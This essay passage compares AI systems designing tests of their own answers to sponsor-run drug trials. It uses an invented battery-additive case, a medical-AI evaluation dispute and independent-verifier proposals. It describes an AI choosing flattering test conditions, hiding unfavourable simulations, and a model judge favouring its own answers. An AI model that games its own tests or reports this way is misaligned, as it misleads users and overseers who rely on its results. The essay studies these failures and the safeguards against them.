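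The difference is far too large to be luck. It is about nine standard errors if losses vary between cells with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, instead of the customary 5%. The additive would meet that threshold too, and a second laboratory would get the same result.

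But the vans' batteries run at about 45 °C, and the company replaces them once they have lost 20 points of capacity. In this invented example, the new additive protects the cells only until it runs out, after 400 cycles at 25 °C or 100 cycles at 45 °C. At 45 °C, its residue then speeds up ageing.

| Test | New additive | No additive | Standard additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C, capacity lost after 200 cycles | 2.0 points | 4.0 points | 2.5 points |
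| 25 °C, cycles until replacement | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 45 °C, capacity lost after 200 cycles | 7.0 points | 8.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 45 °C, cycles until replacement | 460 | 500 | 800 |

If the company switched to the new additive, its batteries would last 460 cycles instead of 800. The AI's test hid this by using a weak baseline, a mild temperature and a short run. Correcting any two of these would have exposed the problem, but correcting only one would still have left the new additive ahead. For example, an engineer who worried about heat and repeated the test at 45 °C, with everything else unchanged, would have seen the new additive lose 7 points and the baseline lose 8, and felt reassured.

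The AI may not have meant to mislead anyone. Its recommendation would have been good for a company that used no additive and sold its vans in a cool country, because the batteries would have lasted 20% longer.

### A test picked from 40 simulations

Suppose the AI had simulated 40 tests before proposing one, covering every combination of two baselines, two temperatures, two lengths and five charging speeds. The new additive passes 12 of them, and a much better additive would pass 36. In either case the AI would propose a test that the additive passes, so the company learns nothing from the pass about which kind of additive it has. If the company had instead picked one of the 40 tests at random, the better additive would have passed 90% of the time and the worse one 30%, so a pass would have tripled the odds that the additive was the better kind.

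The AI has selected conditions in which its additive really does better, so the additive will do better again if the same test is rerun. A sponsor that reports the best of twenty trials of a useless drug has instead picked a lucky result.

The company should still allow the simulations. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that an AI check a new protocol by computer before anyone carries it out, since this can reveal unsafe actions and impossible schedules. But the company should ask for the whole list of simulated tests and their predicted results. If it saw that most of the 28 predicted failures were at 45 °C, it would know to test at that temperature.

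### Six choices and their counterparts

The next table applies the same reasoning to each choice sponsors make. The fourth column rates the evidence from AI systems, not from drug trials.

| Choice in a drug trial | Counterpart in an AI's test | Prediction | Present evidence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Rival explanation, such as "any additive would help" | A pass rules out "no effect" but not the strongest rival | Indirect: few AI research systems check for rival causes | The questioner names the rival |
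| Dose | Test settings, such as temperature | The settings suit the answer | No direct test in the experiments above | The questioner states the conditions of use before seeing the answer |
| Patients | Input cases, such as types of cell | The cases are easy or too alike | Good for thin coverage, weak for deliberate choice | Someone else adds cases the AI has not seen |
| Endpoint | Proxy measure, such as early capacity loss | The measure improves more than the outcome | Mixed: one system substituted its own measures, but neither system tested consistently chose the flattering one | The questioner fixes the measure in advance |
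| Duration | Time horizon | The test ends before the fault appears | Indirect: coding agents' unnoticed mistakes caused later failures | The test runs until the outcome occurs, or checks continue after acceptance |
| Unseen results | Private trial runs, such as simulations | The questioner sees the best of many | Good: two research systems favoured versions with high test scores | The AI hands over a log of every run, and someone else runs new cases |

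The evidence is strongest for the predictions about input cases and private runs. The predictions about settings and duration rest mainly on the record of drug trials and on the general argument that whoever chooses a test can choose one that favors them.

A rival explanation can be a better alternative, such as the standard additive, or another cause of the same result. Suppose the AI's recipe also tells the company to dry the battery fluid more thoroughly. If only the cells with the new additive get the drier fluid, the test cannot separate the two effects. Ding and colleagues describe this fault in AI research systems that change a method, a dataset and a setting at once and credit the improvement to the method. These systems confirm that an experiment ran and a number changed, but seldom that only one thing differed between the groups. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* gives a useful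 standard, which is that the possible outcomes of an experiment should distinguish the hypothesis from its alternatives.

A log of private runs helps only if someone can find the problems in it. In experiments by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, an AI auditor with access to the logs and code caught 78% of the projects that had a given fault, but also flagged 30% of those that did not. If 100 of 1,000 projects had the fault, the auditor would flag 78 of them and 270 of the others. It was a small model from 2025, and a current one might do better. Ding and colleagues cite a more promising method, in which researchers reran an AI's work with one step changed to find which decision had caused a result. This was far more reliable than having another AI read the record, which did little better than guessing.

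### Redesigning the battery test

Before it asks its question, the company should write down what it already knows. Its cells contain the standard additive, they run at up to 45 °C, and it replaces a battery after a loss of 20 points. These facts determine most of the design of a better test. The company prepares ten cells with the new additive and ten with the standard one, treats them identically otherwise, and cycles them at 45 °C until they have lost 20 points. It assigns the cells to the two groups at random, and the technician who measures them does not know which is which. It also decides beforehand how much longer the new cells must last to justify a change, say 10%.

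At three cycles a day, the AI's test takes 67 days. The redesigned test takes about nine months, because the standard cells last 800 cycles. The new additive falls behind the standard one after about 120 cycles, and by day 67 its cells have lost 7 points, compared with 5 for the standard cells. The company would therefore have a clear warning by the time the additive would have passed the AI's test. An early lag should not always end a test, because another additive might start badly but last longer. The full nine months are necessary only for an additive that keeps up, and keeping up gives the company some reason to think the wait is worthwhile.

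A questioner who did not know which conditions mattered could draw several at random. If the company drew four of the 40 tests and required the additive to pass at least three, it would accept the better additive 96% of the time and the worse one 7% of the time. A pass would multiply the odds that the additive is the better one by about 13, whereas a pass on the AI's chosen test leaves them unchanged. Random drawing is still second best for this company, because it gives tests at 25 °C the same weight as tests at 45 °C.

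### Where the comparison with drug companies is weaker

A doctor who reads a sponsored trial knows who profits from a good result, and so which way to correct for bias. Nobody knows this about an AI, which may have no interest in passing its own tests and may make them too strict or too lenient. The bias may also vary within the same model. Yin and colleagues had some models write tests through a common software framework and then through their makers' own tools. On a scale from 0 (no better than guessing) to 100 (perfect), the change raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8's tests from 54 to 66 and lowered the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's tests from 53 to 26. A questioner therefore cannot subtract a standard amount for bias, as a doctor might with a sponsored trial. Measures that work whichever way the bias runs are safer, such as random cases and conditions that the questioner has set.

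Drug companies also have something to lose from a misleading trial, because patients can sue them and regulators will remember it when the next application arrives. An AI system doesn't pay damages, though its developer may. The developer also has a reputation to protect, but it did not choose the battery test and may never hear of it. The next version of the model may also behave differently, which makes the earlier version's record less useful.

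On the other hand, an AI answers far more questions than a company develops drugs, so a questioner can learn about it from a sample of its answers, faster than any regulator could learn as much about one drug company. Suppose the battery company and others like it accept 1,000 answers based on the AI's own tests, then put a random 50 of them through stricter tests. If 10% of the accepted answers are wrong, the audit is almost certain to find at least one wrong answer. If 2% are wrong, the chance is 64%.

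The gap in expertise is probably wider with AI. An FDA statistician has usually seen trials of similar drugs and can recognise an odd dose or a soft endpoint. The battery company may never have heard of the reaction that exhausts the new additive, but it knows how its vans are used, and in the example that was enough. Questioners will be most at risk when they understand neither the mechanism nor the conditions that matter, such as when the AI proposes a material for a device nobody has built yet.

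The analogy with drug trials is closer for batteries, crops or building materials, which take months or years to test, than for software, where a questioner can easily replace the supplied test. But cheap computing also helps the answerer, which can try 40 tests in simulation for almost nothing. Whichever side does more testing benefits, and a questioner who only reruns the supplied test gains nothing from the cheap computing.

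Perhaps the largest difference is that an AI's answer and its test may share a mistake. Suppose the AI's simulation leaves out the reaction that uses up the additive. All 40 simulated tests predict a pass, and the AI proposes the one at 25 °C because it is easy to run. The company gets the same worthless pass as before, even though the AI didn't choose the test to please the company. A complete log would show 40 predicted successes and, if anything, increase the company's confidence. Fines or a promise of honesty wouldn't help either, because the mistake isn't deliberate. A real test at 45 °C would expose the mistake whether it came from self-interest or ignorance, which is a good reason to put independent test conditions ahead of disclosure.

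Copies of one AI system might be giving thousands of companies the same wrong advice and the same weak test of it. Drug research has shared mistakes too, such as the belief that suppressing extra heartbeats would save lives, but rival companies, regulators and university researchers seldom share all their assumptions.

### Let the AI propose and someone else choose

A serious objection to taking the choice of test away from the AI is that the system that worked out the answer may be best able to identify the most revealing experiment. It might, for instance, propose a two-day chemical measurement that can detect whether the new additive is breaking down. A company that ignored this suggestion and cycled its cells for nine months would learn more slowly and spend more. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* treats inventing such experiments as the central task of experimental science, and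 distinguishes it from choosing well from a fixed list. Adam, an early robot scientist, could choose among growth experiments, but people had specified the actions and measurements it could use. Restricting a more capable AI to such a list would waste much of its value.

It is less clear how much of this knowledge AI systems have today. Ding and colleagues cite tests in which models given only a topic and a research question proposed hypotheses that differed from the eventual findings. The hypotheses came closer only as the models received details of the experiment. Ding and colleagues infer that an AI often cannot identify which design would separate its hypothesis from the rivals until people have supplied much of that design.

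However, accepting the objection does not require letting the AI make the final choice of tests. It can propose tests while another party selects among them, adds to them or draws the cases at random. For each proposed test, the AI would state in advance what result it expects if its answer is right and what it expects if the main rival is right. Suppose it estimates that a lasting additive passes the two-day measurement 95% of the time and a short-lived one 5%. A pass would then multiply the odds that the additive is lasting by 19. For the original test at 25 °C, honest estimates would be close to 100% for both, so the company could see that there was no point in running it.

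The company would still have to check these estimates, because the AI may be wrong about them or have an incentive to exaggerate. The company can do this by trying the measurement on additives whose behaviour it already knows. Yin and colleagues similarly recommend that a software test should accept a known correct solution and other solutions that the task permits. Here, the measurement should pass the standard additive and another good one with different chemistry, and fail one known to break down in heat. If the bad additive passes, the company learns in two days that the test is useless.

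If the AI leaves every test that its additive would fail off the list, any random draw from that list will produce a pass. Whoever draws the tests therefore needs the right to add others, and should keep some of these secret until the AI has committed to an answer. Otherwise the AI could search for an additive that does well on those particular tests.

The selector could be an engineer at the company, an outside laboratory or a second AI. A second AI is the cheapest option, but models make some of the same mistakes, so it should have different information or a different task, such as finding conditions in which the additive fails. Ding and colleagues describe a similar system, called Popper, that designs and runs a series of statistical tests intended to refute a hypothesis. But a tester rewarded only for failures has its own bias. If it could choose any conditions, it could fail a good additive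 by testing it at 90 °C, so the company should still set the range.

### A study that divided the roles

A dispute over medical AI shows how such a division can work. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared the company OpenEvidence's AI tool, which answers doctors' clinical questions, with three general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Doctors judged which of two answers to a question in their own specialty was better, without knowing which system had written each one.

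| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Planning the data collection | OpenEvidence and two of the researchers |
| Supplying the main set of questions | OpenEvidence, from its own users |
| Recruiting and paying the doctors | OpenEvidence |
| Specifying the analysis in advance | Three researchers with no affiliation to the company |
| Carrying out the analysis | One of those three, who did not know which system was which |

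OpenEvidence did best. For accuracy, the share of comparisons it won was 25 percentage points higher than the share it lost. That difference was about −2 points for Claude and for Gemini, and −21 for GPT-5.5.

The division of roles prevented some problems known from drug trials. The company could not switch to a more flattering endpoint after seeing the results or hide a bad result in the analysis. The researchers also published the questions, answers and ratings, so others can check their work.

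The study did less to keep the choice of test from favoring OpenEvidence. Its main questions came from doctors who had chosen to ask OpenEvidence, and who may take other kinds of question elsewhere. On questions from HealthBench, a separate public benchmark, the company's lead for accuracy was smaller, at 14 points, though the drop could be due to chance. The researchers also gave the general-purpose models little special prompting, while OpenEvidence had built its product to answer doctors' questions. They acknowledge that tailored instructions might have improved the other models, which recalls the complaint that sponsors test a rival's drug at less than its best dose. But a doctor who types a question into a general chatbot gives it no special instructions either, so the comparison may fairly reflect ordinary use.

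The choice of raters raises a further doubt. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors; 214 (1.8%) responded and 149 completed the evaluation. About half of those who completed it had accounts with the company. OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 34 points among doctors with accounts and by 23 among the others, so familiarity may have increased the lead but cannot explain all of it.

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion, that general-purpose models did better than specialised tools. A peer reviewer of the first version submitted to *Nature Medicine* found "fundamental flaws" in the study's design, according to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026). Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that the researchers responded to the reviewers by adding 100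 questions based on real queries from doctors and having 12 doctors rate the answers without knowing their source. The general-purpose models still did better, so the original conclusion held up under a better test that an outside party had demanded.

OpenEvidence called for the article's retraction. It alleged that the researchers had wanted to use its software in a competing product and had not disclosed this. Eric Oermann, who led the work, replied that the researchers had disclosed their relevant interests and that they stood by the results.

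The two studies resemble the schizophrenia trials in which each company's drug beat the others. According to Feng and colleagues, the questions in the earlier study came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, and theirs came from OpenEvidence. In each study, the kind of system that supplied the questions won. That may be a coincidence, since the studies also differed in their raters, scoring and model versions, and OpenEvidence also did well on HealthBench. In a fairer comparison, half the questions would come from each source, each developer would choose the settings for its own system, and someone with no stake in the result would handle the sampling and recruit the doctors.

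AI judges would not adequately replace the doctors. Feng and colleagues had the three general-purpose models rate the same pairs of answers. The models mostly agreed with the doctors about which system was best, but GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, even though it was not told which they were. Its rankings of the four systems tended slightly toward the reverse of the doctors' rankings.

### Evaluators that companies pay but do not choose

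OpenEvidence helped plan the test of its own product and paid the people who carried it out. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose a sharper separation between company and evaluator in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, whose administrator would assign a qualified evaluator to each AI system. Evaluators would compete for the work by submitting evaluation plans, so the evaluator and the fund would choose the test instead of the company. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the necessary skills, but it could not pick a lenient one.

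To limit bias in either direction, evaluators would not earn more for a favourable finding or for discovering more failures. The fund would keep a reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block its use.

Kalkar and colleagues cite credit ratings as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and could go to another agency if the first refused a top rating. They also use the fees that drug companies pay the FDA as a precedent, though those companies still design and run the trials. Their proposal would separate the roles much further than drug regulation does.

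Under the proposal, the evaluator would still depend on the company for access to its system and records, and a fund that assigned all the work could come under political or commercial pressure. All four researchers also belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so their field stands to gain from compulsory evaluation. Current practice falls short of the proposal. A California law passed in September 2026 sets out how organisations can qualify as independent verifiers, but does not require any developer to use one. An Illinois law will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, but only of catastrophic risks.

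Nobody could set up a national fund each time an AI recommended a battery additive. But an evaluator could measure in advance how often a particular AI system, on a particular kind of question, proposes tests that its wrong answers pass. The evaluator would give the system many battery problems with known solutions, collect the tests it wrote, and run them on right and wrong answers. Kalkar and colleagues stress that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined, so the evaluator would need to update the figure for each new model. The figure would at least tell the van company how much weight to give the AI's test before deciding whether to pay for a test of its own.
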